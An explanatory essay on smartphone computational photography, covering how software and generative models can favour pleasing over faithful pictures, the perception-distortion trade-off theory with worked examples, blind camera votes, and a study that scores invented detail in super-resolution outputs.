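# Consumer AI that favours pleasing output over faithful output, and how it can be disclosed

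## How a phone makes a picture, and what it means for the picture to be faithful

Smartphone cameras process every picture with software before the owner sees it, and on many current phones that software includes models trained on other pictures. During the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, the software in one such phone, the Xiaomi 17 Ultra, misidentified the Sun as the Moon and drew a lunar surface onto it, according to Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography* (2026). Owners had photographed the Sun through a protective filter, which made it appear as a dark orange disc, and Digital Camera World's *I can't stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* (2026) attributed the mistake to the disc's resemblance to the Moon.

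Whether this was an ordinary camera error or something of a different kind depends on what happens between the light and the finished file.

### From light to a viewable picture

Phones rely on software because their cameras are tiny. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Google and York University, gives the size of a typical phone sensor as about 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 for a full-size sensor in a single-lens reflex camera. A phone's small aperture collects about a hundredth as much light as the larger camera's, but its processor has about a hundred times the computing power. The survey says the processing is meant to produce a high-quality, "visually pleasing" photo, so appeal was a design goal well before generative AI arrived. A modern phone can apply more than a dozen processing steps to each picture, according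 to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), and their order varies somewhat between makers.

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes. Each one turns the light that reaches it into an electrical charge, which the camera stores as a number. Software then corrects these numbers. It subtracts the small positive reading that a photodiode gives even in total darkness. It brightens the edges of the picture, where the sensor receives less light than at the centre, by amounts that the manufacturer measured in the factory. Where a photodiode is dead, it fills in a value from the neighbouring ones. The corrected numbers come from the light in this scene and what the manufacturer knows about the camera.

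Photodiodes measure brightness, not colour, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the sensor and each pixel records only one of the three colours. *Demosaicing* estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels, giving more weight to those that resemble the pixel in question so that edges stay sharp. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates, though the standard method bases them on readings a pixel or two away in the same scene.

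The readings also contain noise, which is random variation that comes partly from the electronics and partly from light arriving in discrete photons. An old way to reduce it is to average each pixel with similar ones nearby. This uses only information from the scene being photographed, but it loses some fine texture. Many current systems use a neural network instead.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers give it many example inputs paired with the outputs they want, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers after each batch of examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The final numbers reflect the patterns in the examples, such as what skin, brick or foliage usually looks like.

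*Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline of this sort from Samsung's AI Center in Toronto. Its noise-removal network learned from pairs of noisy and clean images. Because photographing clean originals takes a long time, the team made the clean images by running the noisy ones through the AI noise remover in Adobe Lightroom. The network thus learned to imitate another network's estimate of the image without noise. This hardly matters in bright light, because the sensor readings leave little to guess. In dimmer light, more of the result comes from what the networks learned from other pictures.

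A better way to reduce noise is to collect more light from the same scene. When the owner presses the button, the phone records a burst, typically of two to eight frames, and the software aligns and merges them. Random errors differ from frame to frame, so averaging N frames reduces the noise by a factor of about √N, and eight frames cut it to a little over a third. A burst can also add real detail. Because the phone moves slightly in the owner's hand, each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, and the merged picture resolves details that no single frame did. According to Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, Pixel phones use this method for zoom up to 30 times. Everything in a merged burst comes from the scene, though the frames are recorded at slightly different moments.

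Next come tone and colour. White balance compensates for the tint of the lighting, and tone mapping adjusts contrast so that shadows and highlights both survive on a screen. In the Samsung researchers' pipeline, tone mapping applies this curve to each brightness value x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = xᵃ / (xᵃ + (c(1 − x))ᵇ)

When a, b and c all equal 1, the formula reduces to x and the picture does not change. Other values deepen the shadows, lift the midtones or soften the highlights. For any positive values the curve keeps rising, so a brighter input still gives a brighter output. The software also applies a version that varies from region to region. This lets it brighten a dark face without bleaching the sky, but a brighter input in one region may then come out darker than a dimmer input in another. Small networks compute the settings from each photograph, but they learned which settings are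 good from finished reference pictures, so the pattern of light and dark comes from the scene while the taste applied to it comes from those reference pictures. Afifi and colleagues can render a single raw file (the sensor's stored readings) in several styles by loading a different set of trained numbers for each.

### Steps that draw on other pictures

Traditional sharpening exaggerates existing differences in brightness at edges. Learned sharpening uses a network trained on pairs of soft and crisp versions of the same pictures to replace a soft patch with a crisp one that is likely given that training. The position of an edge still depends on the scene, but the fine texture beside it may depend largely on the training pictures.

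Many phones also sort scenes into types and process each type differently. Samsung says its Scene Optimiser uses a network that has learned the Moon's shapes, from crescent to full, to find the Moon in the frame, then darkens the sky around it, merges more than ten frames, and runs a learned "detail enhancement engine" on the result. The recognition step determines which model runs next but adds no detail itself. If it misidentifies the subject, the picture is processed by a model built for a different one, as happened with the eclipse.

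*Enhancement* is any processing meant to make a picture look better, which includes all the steps above from noise removal onward. In *generative enhancement*, a model adds plausible new detail based on what it learned from other pictures. The model is usually a diffusion model. To make one, developers add random noise to pictures in many small steps until almost nothing else remains, and train a network to reverse the steps. The trained network can turn pure noise into a convincing picture of something that never existed. It can also start from a blurry photograph, which influences the result but doesn't fully determine it.

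Google says that beyond 30 times zoom, its phones use generative AI to rebuild the distant image with "new, detail-rich pixels". Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use of AI yet* (2025) describes a test of the technique, in which a diffusion model enlarged the same low-resolution face threefold in eight separate runs with identical settings. The eight results differed in their eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and bone structure. Because the input was the same each time, these differences cannot have come from it. The original face was AI-generated, and the test did not use Google's own zoom feature, which avoids altering people.

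What a model produces also depends on what its developers reward. Ordinary diffusion training rewards output that resembles real pictures, but developers can also use *preference training* to reward output that people like. In a common version, they show people two outputs for the same input, record which one they prefer, and fit a second model to predict those choices. They then adjust the first model until its outputs earn high predicted scores. Chatbot developers use this method widely, and it also works on image models. It rewards accuracy only as far as the raters notice it and care about it, and a rater who has never seen the distant building cannot mark a picture down for adding a window to it.

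A camera can reflect someone's taste even if its training used no ratings. Afifi and colleagues trained their tone and colour networks to reproduce reference pictures in a given style, so whoever devised the style had already set the target.

### Faithful and pleasing pictures

A picture is *faithful* if what the camera recorded determines its content, within a stated margin of error. For a chatbot's answer, the facts take the place of the recording. A picture is *pleasing* if people rate it highly or choose it over others, whether or not it is accurate. A picture is often both. For example, one merged from a burst of frames is usually closer to the scene and nicer to look at than a single noisy frame. The two qualities diverge where the camera did not record enough detail and the software must either leave a blur or fill it with detail that was not recorded.

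*Invented detail*, which researchers also call hallucination, is detail in the output that the recorded data do not support. It can still be accurate. Nearly the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, so a model that had memorised that side could add every crater in the right place to a blurred white disc. The craters would still be invented, because the model would draw the same ones even if an impact had just added another.

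A *silent alteration* is a change, large or small, that nobody tells the photographer or the viewer about at the time. Samsung explains its Moon processing on its website and tells owners how to switch it off. This is some disclosure, but it doesn't inform an owner who takes a picture without having read it. Google's generative zoom is less silent. Johnson (2025), in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, reported that the phone saves the original next to the rebuilt version and attaches a signed record of the AI editing. However, a friend who receives only the rebuilt picture, in an app that does not display the record, still gets no notice of the change.

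### The objection that every photograph is processed

If most of the colour in any digital photograph is estimated, it may seem arbitrary to single out one later step as the point where the picture stops being real. Phone makers have publicly raised this objection, but they disagree about what follows from it.

Patrick Chomet, then Samsung's head of customer experience, went furthest. In TechRadar's *'There is no such thing as a real picture'*, he answered a question about AI editing on the Galaxy S24 by arguing that a sensor only ever reproduces what is in front of it, and that nobody can say where reality ended once AI has optimised the zoom, focus and scene. "There is no real picture, full stop," he said. But in the same interview he distinguished customers who want to capture a moment as accurately as possible from those who want to make something new, and said there was a big need to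 tell "the real and the new" apart. It is hard to see what that need could be if no picture is real.

Isaac Reynolds, who leads the Pixel camera team at Google, has offered two different arguments. In August 2024 he told Wired that edits can make a picture "authentic to your memory" even if it is not authentic to a particular millisecond. The following month, The Verge's *Let's compare Apple, Google, and Samsung's definitions of a photo* compared his remark with statements from Google's rivals. His argument judges a picture by its owner's memory instead of by what the camera recorded, and nobody else can check a picture against that memory. A year later, speaking to Johnson for The Verge about the new zoom, he argued instead that camera algorithms have always improved detail and produced unwanted artifacts, and that "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts."

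Apple's executives insist that a photograph should show something that happened. Jon McCormack, who runs its camera software, told The Verge in September 2024 that a photograph is "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened" (quoted in Gruber, 2024, *Nilay Patel's iPhone 16 Pro Review Addresses the Nilay-Patel-iest of Questions*). A month later Craig Federighi, the company's head of software, told The Wall Street Journal that Apple wanted to help purvey "accurate information, not fantasy". According to PetaPixel's *Apple Wants to Keep Smartphone Photos True to Real Life* (2024), he also described a long internal debate over whether to let people erase a water bottle that had been there when they took the picture, though Apple did release the eraser.

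In June 2026 McCormack repeated to Wired, in *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, that "A photograph is of something that actually happened." McCormack was discussing tools that generate new pixels, one to widen a picture beyond its frame and another to shift its perspective. Apple confines the generated parts to the background and leaves the main subject's face alone. But the camera recorded nothing beyond the frame, so anything added there is invented, even though the owner asked for it. McCormack's definition therefore fits the added margins less well than the middle of the picture.

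The objection is right that phone pictures need processing. When Apple (2026) introduced a verified-photo mode for the iPhone 18 Pro, it noted that raw sensor values need demosaicing and lens-shading correction before they are usable as a picture. In the same document, Apple also requires that the finished image "faithfully show what the sensor captured". A processed picture can still be faithful because processing doesn't always break the picture's dependence on the scene.

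That suggests testing any particular detail by asking whether it would have been different if the scene had been different. Demosaicing passes, because the estimated values would change if the red of a coat changed. A merged burst passes for the same reason. The craters on the eclipsed Sun fail, because the Sun has no craters and the phone drew them anyway. Notebookcheck's *Quite embarrassing for Leica* (2026) reported that the same phone took good pictures of the eclipse with the Moon mode off, so the sensor was not at fault.

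A person can sometimes apply the test without taking a second photograph. If two distant signs with different words leave the same grey smudge on the sensor, no processing of the smudge can recover which sign it was. Any legible letters in the finished picture came from something other than the recording. The test also applies to removal. A picture that looks the same with or without a shadow is not evidence about the shadow, although Chomet counted erasing shadows and reflections as true to the wish to capture a moment.

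Reynolds is right that the type of algorithm does not determine whether a picture is faithful. A diffusion model working on a sharp, well-lit input may alter very little, and an older network can invent texture in a dark scene. But the phrase "different artifacts" leaves out whether the viewer can recognise them. Blur, blotches and halos look like faults, so the viewer can tell that the camera had too little information. Reynolds also told Johnson that a diffusion model is "pretty good at killing the artifacts". When it replaces them with a plausible tree, the viewer loses that clue and cannot tell from the picture alone which leaves the camera recorded.

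The test does not always give a clear yes or no, because a detail can depend on the scene to a greater or lesser degree. That dependence weakens as the input gets worse, so the same software can pass at noon but fail at dusk. The test also applies to each detail separately, so it can miss a picture that is misleading as a whole. For example, software that takes each person's best expression from a different frame may show faces that everyone really made, but not all at the same moment.

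Colour and brightness are the hardest cases for faithfulness. Delbracio and colleagues point out that the filters on a sensor do not match the sensitivities of the human eye, which limits how correct any camera's colour measurements can be. A screen also cannot reproduce the full range of light outdoors. Several renderings can therefore look quite different even though they all depend on the scene, and people disagree about which they want. In an August 2026 interview with The Verge, quoted by Gruber (2026), Reynolds said that the gap between what two random people want from their camera "is growing dramatically". Google responded by offering a choice of looks on the Pixel 11. Gruber himself likes grain and dislikes how Apple removes all noise.

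For such cases it often works better to ask a narrower question, whether the picture preserves the comparison that someone needs from it. A warm or cool rendering will usually still show which of two coats was redder. Samsung's Moon processing can fail this test. Samsung says that when its phones photograph the Moon in the early evening, the processing makes the sky darker than it really was. This adds no invented detail to the sky, but someone who used the picture to judge how late it was would get the hour wrong.

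## What theory proves about natural-looking and accurate pictures

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that no software can entirely remove the choice between a blur and invented detail. Once a recording has lost information about the scene, there is a limit to how accurate and how natural-looking the restored pictures can be at the same time. A method can improve in both respects until it reaches that limit. It can then make pictures look more natural only by making them less accurate, whichever measure of accuracy its developers choose.

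### How to score accuracy and naturalness

The theorem concerns an original picture X, the camera's degraded recording of it Y, and the restored picture X̂ that software computes from Y. It applies when several originals could have produced the same recording, as is usual with noise, blur or low resolution.

*Distortion* is the average difference between the true picture X and the restored picture X̂, written E[Δ(X, X̂)]. E is the average over all scenes and recordings, and Δ is any measure of difference that is never negative and is zero for identical pictures. The usual choice for Δ is squared error, which subtracts one picture's values from the other's and squares the results.

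*Perceptual quality* is how closely a system's outputs resemble natural pictures, regardless of whether they match the true scene. Blau and Michaeli measure it by d(p, q), the distance between the distribution of natural pictures, p (how often each possible picture occurs), and the distribution of the system's outputs, q. A distance of zero means perfect perceptual quality. They relate this distance to a game in which a player sees either a real photograph or an output, with equal probability, and has to tell which it is. If d is the total variation distance, a common choice, the best possible player is right with probability ½ + d/2, which is no better than chance when d is zero.

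The second score, perceptual quality, does not depend on the scene in front of the camera. Software that returned real photographs at random, whatever the camera recorded, would have perfect perceptual quality and very high distortion.

A distance of zero is also a stricter standard than most viewers apply. Theis (2024) points out in *What makes an image realistic?* that this is the standard of an ideal observer who can see unlimited examples, whereas people judge one picture or a few. The ideal observer would soon detect software that returned the same excellent photograph every time, though the picture would look real to anyone who saw it once. A phone maker can therefore satisfy many viewers without perfect perceptual quality, and so without giving up as much accuracy as perfect quality would require.

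Distortion is also an average, so a low figure does not rule out an occasional serious mistake, such as a wrong digit on a number plate, which changes only a few pixels.

### Why averaging blurs and choosing invents

Blau and Michaeli illustrate the conflict with an example in which the picture is a single number, X. Suppose X is how much lighter or darker one small patch of a distant wall is than the average patch. On a suitable scale, X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The camera's reading is Y = X + N, where N is random noise that also follows a bell curve and is independent of X.

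Suppose the true values of image patches vary around 0 with variance 1, and each reading adds noise with variance 1. If a patch reads 2, its true value may be 2, or it may be closer to 0 and the noise pushed the reading up. The average of the possible true values, weighted by their probabilities, is 1, half the reading. An average of this kind is always the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. But because it halves every reading, the estimates vary less than real patches do, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, so the texture of a whole wall fades.

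The effect is easy to see in pictures of handwritten digits. Blau and Michaeli added heavy noise to the digits and computed the estimate with the smallest squared error. When a noisy picture could have been any of several digits, this estimate was their average, a blurred grey shape that matched none of them.

They also tried picking the single most probable original. This avoided the blur but failed by returning more and more blanks as the noise increased. Their collection held 54,000 digit pictures and 5,400 identical blanks, so before any recording, a particular digit picture had a probability of 1 in 59,400 and the blank had 1 in 11.

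A third approach, *posterior sampling*, draws one original at random from those that fit the recording, weighting each by its probability given the recording. Each picture then appears in the output exactly as often as it does among natural pictures, so perceptual quality is perfect. Every digit is sharp, but a 3 may come back as an 8. In Android Authority's test, one blurred face produced eight different sharp ones, which is the kind of variation to expect when a model samples from possible originals.

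On average, this random draw has exactly twice the smallest possible squared error. The true original and the drawn one are independent picks from the same set of candidates, so each differs from the candidates' average by the same expected squared amount, which is the error of the averaging method. Because the picks are independent, the expected squared difference between them is the sum of these two amounts. Perfect perceptual quality therefore never requires more than twice the smallest squared error, and often requires less.

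### The trade-off curve

Blau and Michaeli describe the limit by a function:

P(D) = min d(p, q), over all restoration methods for which E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

P(D) measures how far from natural pictures a method's outputs must be, at best, if its average distortion is at most D. P(D) never rises as D rises, because a looser limit on distortion still allows every method that the tighter limit allowed, and may also allow one whose outputs look more natural.

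That alone does not prove a conflict, because the most accurate method might already produce perfectly natural-looking pictures. Two other theorems deal with this possibility. If a single method has the lowest distortion, its outputs may match natural pictures in one special setting, but an arbitrarily small change in the mix of scenes and recordings can break the match. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them does not match. Phone cameras have to handle all kinds of light and subjects, so their makers cannot rely on such a match. Replacing squared error with a more sophisticated distortion measure does not solve the problem.

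A better measure of distortion can make the conflict milder, though. Blau and Michaeli used six measures of distortion to score 16 programs for *super-resolution*, which means producing a higher-resolution picture from a lower-resolution one. No program combined highly natural output with very low distortion by any measure, but the conflict tended to be less severe for measures that capture similarity of content. The programs with the most natural-looking output had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones, close to the theoretical maximum for perfect naturalness.

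For most of the usual distances, P(D) is also convex, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens. A very accurate method can therefore become much more natural-looking for a small loss of accuracy, but the last improvements in naturalness require the largest losses of accuracy.

### What a natural look costs when the recording is poor

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact cost for squared error. They turned the question round and asked how small the error can be if the distance between the outputs and natural pictures may be at most P:

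D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D(P) is the smallest average squared error that any method can achieve under that condition. D* is the smallest with no condition, which the averaging method achieves. P* is the distance between the averaging method's outputs and natural pictures. Distance here means the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the smallest average squared difference that can be achieved by pairing outputs with natural pictures. If P is at least P*, the averaging method already meets the condition, so the term with max is zero and there is no extra error. If P is 0, the outputs must be distributed exactly like natural pictures, and the extra error is the square of P*.

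For the patch of wall, the best estimates all have the form aY, where a works like a contrast setting. The error is aY − X = (a − 1)X + aN, and its average square is (a − 1)² + a²s², where s² is the variance of the noise.

With s² = 1, the error is smallest at a = 1/(1 + s²) = 0.5, where it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. To look natural, the estimates must vary as much as real patches do. This requires a²(1 + s²) = 1, so a = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The error is then 0.293² + 0.50, or about 0.586.

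Freirich and colleagues' formula gives the same result. For two bell curves with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). The standard deviation is 0.707 for the averaging method's estimates and 1 for real patches, so P* = 0.293 and D(0) = 0.50 + 0.293² ≈ 0.586. A fully natural look therefore raises the squared error by 17%.

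With s² = 9, the most accurate setting is a = 0.1, and its error is 0.90. The natural-looking setting is a = 1/√10, or about 0.316. Since P* = 1 − 0.316 = 0.684, its error is 0.90 + 0.684² ≈ 1.37. Someone who ignored the reading and always answered 0 would have an error of 1.00. The natural-looking estimate is worse than this fixed answer whenever the noise variance exceeds 3.

| Average squared error | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 9 |
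|---|---|---|
| Most accurate estimate | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Best fully natural-looking estimate | 0.586 | 1.37 |
| Random draw from the values that fit the reading | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Always answering 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random natural value, ignoring the reading | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The most accurate estimate and the natural-looking one are multiples of the same reading, so they are wrong equally often about whether the patch is lighter or darker than average. The error rate is 25% with noise variance 1 and about 40% with noise variance 9. The two estimates differ in how much contrast they show. For a reading of 3 with noise variance 9, the accurate estimate is 0.3, a faint difference from the average. The natural-looking estimate is 0.95, about the contrast of a typical real patch, so the viewer sees ordinary texture with no sign that the reading barely distinguishes light from dark.

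Long zoom moves a camera from the first column of the table towards the second. The subject covers fewer pixels, so each reading fills a larger part of the enlarged picture and carries less information about any one detail. If the software makes the result look as crisp as a close-up, the fine detail can be further from the truth, on average, than flat grey. The owner may still prefer the crisp version, but its fine detail is poor evidence of what was there.

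Enlargement adds a difficulty that the single patch does not have, because an enlarged picture has more pixels than the camera took readings. In the single-patch example, anyone who knew the contrast setting could undo it and get the reading back. For bell-curve data with fewer readings than unknown values, Freirich and colleagues' recipe for a natural-looking estimate includes a random term that is independent of both the recording and the scene, and so is invented detail in the strictest sense. Where the recording carries no information about a detail, a natural look requires the full doubling of the error. In the table's last two rows, always answering 0 gives an error of 1.00 and a random natural value gives 2.00.

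Less noisy recordings reduce the conflict between looking natural and being accurate. If a phone averages nine readings of the patch, each with noise variance 9, the noise variance falls to 1, and the extra error from making the picture look natural drops from 0.47 to 0.09. If the noise comes from too little light, a lens opening three times as wide has a similar effect because it collects nine times as much light.

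Extra frames help generative enhancement as well. *BurstGP* (Huo, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Samsung's AI Center in Toronto, compared a diffusion model that worked on a single merged picture with a version that worked on all 14 frames of a burst. The 14-frame version was slightly better on both accuracy and perceptual quality. The gain was probably small because the merged picture already combined information from the whole burst.

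### Natural-looking pictures and uncertainty

The risk of invented detail depends on how unpredictable the errors are, as well as on their average size. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Google life-sciences company Verily, proved that this unpredictability also has a minimum, which rises as perceptual quality improves.

Cohen and colleagues measured uncertainty by *entropy power*. For a single number, this is the variance of the bell curve that is equally unpredictable in the information-theory sense. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original once the recording is known. They proved that no method's errors can be less uncertain than this, and that the errors of a method with perfect perceptual quality must be at least twice as uncertain.

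In the patch example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.50 with noise variance 1 and 0.90 with noise variance 9. Perfect perceptual quality, as Cohen and colleagues define it, doubles these to 1.00 and 1.80, the figures for the random draw in the table. The best natural-looking estimate has lower figures, 0.586 and 1.37, because it meets a less strict definition. Blau and Michaeli require only that the outputs as a whole resemble natural pictures, and a fixed contrast setting can achieve that. Cohen and colleagues require that, for each recording separately, the outputs vary as the originals that fit that recording do, and only posterior sampling achieves this. The doubling therefore applies to systems that sample from the possible originals, as many diffusion methods try to do. Other ways of producing a natural look can add less error.

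Cohen and colleagues treat high uncertainty as a sign of hallucination, but their measure of uncertainty, entropy power, does not count false windows or letters. It is also hard to estimate for whole pictures, so their experiments used an upper bound. None of the programs they tested for super-resolution or for filling in missing areas had both low uncertainty and high perceptual quality. This agrees with the theorem, although the upper bound makes it weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

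### Choosing a point on the curve

The limit forces developers to compromise, but they can choose the balance between accuracy and a natural look. Blau and Michaeli trained networks to minimise distortion plus λ times a penalty for outputs that a second network could distinguish from real pictures. As they raised λ, the restored digits went from blurry and accurate to sharp and less accurate. However, they had to train a separate network for each value of λ.

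Freirich and colleagues proved that two networks are enough for squared error. If one gives the most accurate estimate X* and the other gives the best fully natural-looking estimate X̂₀, a weighted average reaches every point between them:

X̂(P) = (1 − P/P*) X̂₀ + (P/P*) X*

An equal blend of the most accurate picture and the fully natural-looking one halves the accurate picture's distance from natural pictures, and adds only a quarter of the extra error that the fully natural-looking picture has. For the patch with noise variance 1, the blend's error is 0.521. When the team blended the outputs of two existing super-resolution programs, one accurate and one natural-looking, the results came closer to the estimated limit than those of the 12 programs they had evaluated.

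In 2026 researchers showed ways to adjust the balance between accuracy and natural appearance with a single trained model. In *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an existing diffusion model first to compute a low-error estimate, then to remove noise they had added to it. More noise erases more of the first estimate, which the model replaces with natural-looking detail. At the maximum noise level, the method becomes ordinary posterior sampling.

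In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) instead trained a network with an adjustable setting called the lookahead. The network moves a noisy picture step by step along a path towards a clean one, and the lookahead sets how much of the remaining path each step takes into account. The shortest lookahead gives the averaging estimate, and the longest gives a natural-looking picture. They proved that the settings follow the best possible trade-off curve between accuracy and natural appearance for bell-curve data that varies equally in every direction, and they saw similar behaviour on photographs of faces and animals.

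One test involved restoring animal pictures with 90% of the pixels missing. Moving from the shortest to the longest lookahead lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of accuracy, from 24.99 to 23.23 decibels. Each loss of 3 decibels doubles the squared error, so this drop raised it by about 50%. In return, the measured distance from real animal pictures fell from 13.49 to 9.11. When the task was to fill in one large missing block, a longer lookahead did not always make the pictures more natural.

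The Samsung-led system comes closest to a phone's own processing, since it starts from a burst of raw frames. A dial from 0 to 1 adds the diffusion model's corrections to a conventional merged picture. On synthetic bursts, Huo and colleagues measured accuracy by PSNR and quality by MUSIQ, a program that rates a picture without access to the original:

| Dial setting | PSNR (decibels) | MUSIQ score |
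|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.55 | 45.69 |
| 0.4 | 36.23 | 46.21 |
| 1 | 34.29 | 46.72 |

With the dial at 0.4, the system gets half of the available rise in the quality score for about 8% more squared error. Getting the other half brings the increase in error to about 68%. The theory predicts this pattern, in which early improvements add less error than later ones. Huo and colleagues set the dial to 1 by default, but a phone maker could choose a lower setting or let the owner choose.

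None of this work proves anything about which pictures people like. Software that matched natural pictures would produce dull skies as often as they occur, but many owners would rather have blue ones. The theorem also doesn't justify every departure from the scene. In good light the recording loses little information, so accuracy and a natural look hardly conflict, and a sky that comes out bluer than it was reflects someone's taste.

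Quality scores also measure naturalness imperfectly. Huo and colleagues found that their outputs sometimes scored higher than the true picture, probably because the true picture contained some noise. In their tests on synthetic bursts, the highest average score, 60.42, went to a version whose diffusion model they had not adapted to the task. Its pictures had severe artifacts and a PSNR of only 28.89 decibels.

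## What controlled studies find about preference and invented detail

Experiments can measure which pictures people will choose, though the result depends on what the raters could see. The trade-off between accuracy and a natural look does not predict those choices.

### Votes by people who had not seen the scene

The largest collections of ratings from people who never saw the scene come from the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee, who began running blind camera votes in 2018. For the 2020 vote, his team photographed the same subject from the same position with each phone, using autofocus. They posted the pictures in pairs on Twitter and Instagram, labelled only with letters, and the more popular picture in each pair advanced to the next round. Viewers cast more than 10 million votes, according to PetaPixel's *Results From This Blind Smartphone Camera Test Will Surprise You* (2020). Brownlee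 said, "This isn't a scientific test at all."

In 2022 he moved the vote to a dedicated website, where people repeatedly chose the better of two unlabelled photos. 9to5Google's *Google Pixel 6a and Pixel 7 Pro take top slots* lists 16 competing phones. iPhone in Canada's *Google Beats Apple in 2022 ‘Blind’ Smartphone Camera Challenge* (2022) gives the turnout as more than 600,000 people and 21.2 million votes, or about 35 votes each. Brownlee ranked the phones with the Elo system, which chess organisations use for players. Each phone has a rating R, and in its usual form the system predicts that phone A will beat phone B with probability

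1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A phone rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them. The ratings are based only on votes, so a high rating means people often chose the phone's pictures, whether or not those pictures matched the scene.

The 2023 vote compared 20 phones and, according to Notebookcheck, drew 20 million votes. Brownlee's team took pictures with each phone's default settings in daylight, low light and portrait mode. Android Central's *Google Pixels and foldables shine in MKBHD's blind smartphone camera test* reported that the Pixel 7a, the cheapest phone Google then sold, won overall, ahead of the Pixel 8 Pro and the Pixel Fold. Voters do not necessarily prefer the pictures from a maker's most expensive camera.

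Brownlee also tried to work out why voters chose the photos they did, and found that they mostly picked the brightest ones with the most contrast (Levytam, 2018, *iPhone XS, iPhone X, Pixel 3 Knocked Out In First Round*). In 2020 he put more weight on white balance. He concluded that when two pictures matched in content and brightness, voters chose the one with slightly stronger colour, up to a point. The iPhone 12 Pro Max took a sharp, detailed picture but lost in the first round, which he blamed on its bluish tint and washed-out sky. A separate vote went to the brightly coloured pictures of the Vivo X90 Pro+, and its organiser wondered whether such tests simply reward colour (nextpit, *46,000 Votes! You Have Spoken*).

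These explanations are plausible, but the votes cannot confirm them because the competing pictures differed in brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness at once. To isolate the effect of colour, an experimenter would have to change only the colour of a single picture. The websites that showed the pictures also affected the result. In the 2020 final, a photo of two pumpkins looked different on Twitter and Instagram, and the two audiences voted quite differently.

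Colour scientists distinguish exact reproduction, which matches the colours of the scene, from preferred reproduction, which departs from them because viewers like the result better. Brownlee's voters clearly had preferences, but they could not compare the pictures with the true colours, so their votes cannot show how far the winning pictures departed from the scene. Some winners may have been more accurate than the pictures they beat. Brownlee noticed that the iPhone's cool tint gave his skin an odd hue, and he guessed that makers tolerate such a tint because it shows less on fairer skin and makes skies bluer. If so, a warmer picture of him could have been both more pleasing and more faithful.

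Blind votes give makers a commercial reason to care about immediate appeal, because millions of people take part and the technology press reports the winners. The margins can be small. Notebookcheck's *Blind camera test* (2026) reports that the Vivo X300 Pro beat a Pixel by 47% to 45% in the final of a vote among users of the comparison site Versus. But the votes don't show how a maker trained its software. A company could win by adjusting brightness and white balance without adding any detail, and it could add detail for reasons unrelated to votes.

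### A score for invented detail

To find out whether attractive pictures contain more invented detail, researchers need the true picture for comparison. They usually take a sharp photograph, degrade it with software, and use a super-resolution model to restore it. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a study from Samsung's AI Center in Toronto and the University of Waterloo, did this and then asked people to judge how much detail the models had invented.

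The team defined a hallucination in two parts:

- Content in the output that could not plausibly have been present in the low-resolution input is always a hallucination. Some realistic combination of blurring, shrinking and noise should be able to turn the output back into the input.
- Content that differs from the true picture is a hallucination to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as anomalous.

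The second part means the definition doesn't cover all invented detail. If a model covers a distant tree with natural-looking leaves that were never there, the score may hardly reflect them. The team acknowledges that its method can reduce only visually implausible hallucinations and that plausible ones may remain. Plausible hallucinations are worse for someone who wants to use a photograph as a record.

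The study illustrates five types of error:

| Type | What happens in the picture |
|---|---|
| Incorrect semantics | The model changes what something is, as when it put feathers on a stone |
| Jarring changes to the scene | The general subject survives, but parts of it look wrong |
| Distorted details | Textures are noticeably wrong |
| Loss of important details | Something that a viewer would notice is missing |
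| Text errors | Letters or words come out wrong, even though few pixels change |

Eleven people rated 276 outputs, made by running 92 degraded pictures through three diffusion models (PASD, SeeSR and StableSR). The raters could see both the degraded input and the true picture. Ratings ran from 1 (significant hallucinations, such as invented objects or distorted faces) to 5 (minimal or none).

Human ratings are slow to collect, so the team also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that accepts pictures, to apply the same scale, instructing it not to penalise mere blur or missing detail. The Spearman correlation between its ratings and the human averages was 0.54, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). GPT-4o's ratings were about as far from the human average as a typical individual rater's, so it can reasonably serve as one more rater,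 but it is a less reliable substitute for the whole panel. With a sample of 276, the correlation is only a rough estimate.

GPT-4o then scored 12,000 outputs, 3,000 each from the three diffusion models and Swin2SR. Swin2SR is a network that does not generate detail by sampling and tends to blur where it is uncertain. GPT-4o rated 19% of Swin2SR's outputs 1 or 2, compared with 25% of StableSR's, 38% of SeeSR's and 57% of PASD's. The share varied widely among the diffusion models, but the models tended to do poorly on the same images.

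### Why a high quality rating is no reassurance

The 12,000 scores let the team check whether existing measures of picture quality detect hallucination. One such measure, MUSIQ, was trained to predict human ratings. Like Brownlee's voters, it rates pictures without anything to compare them against.

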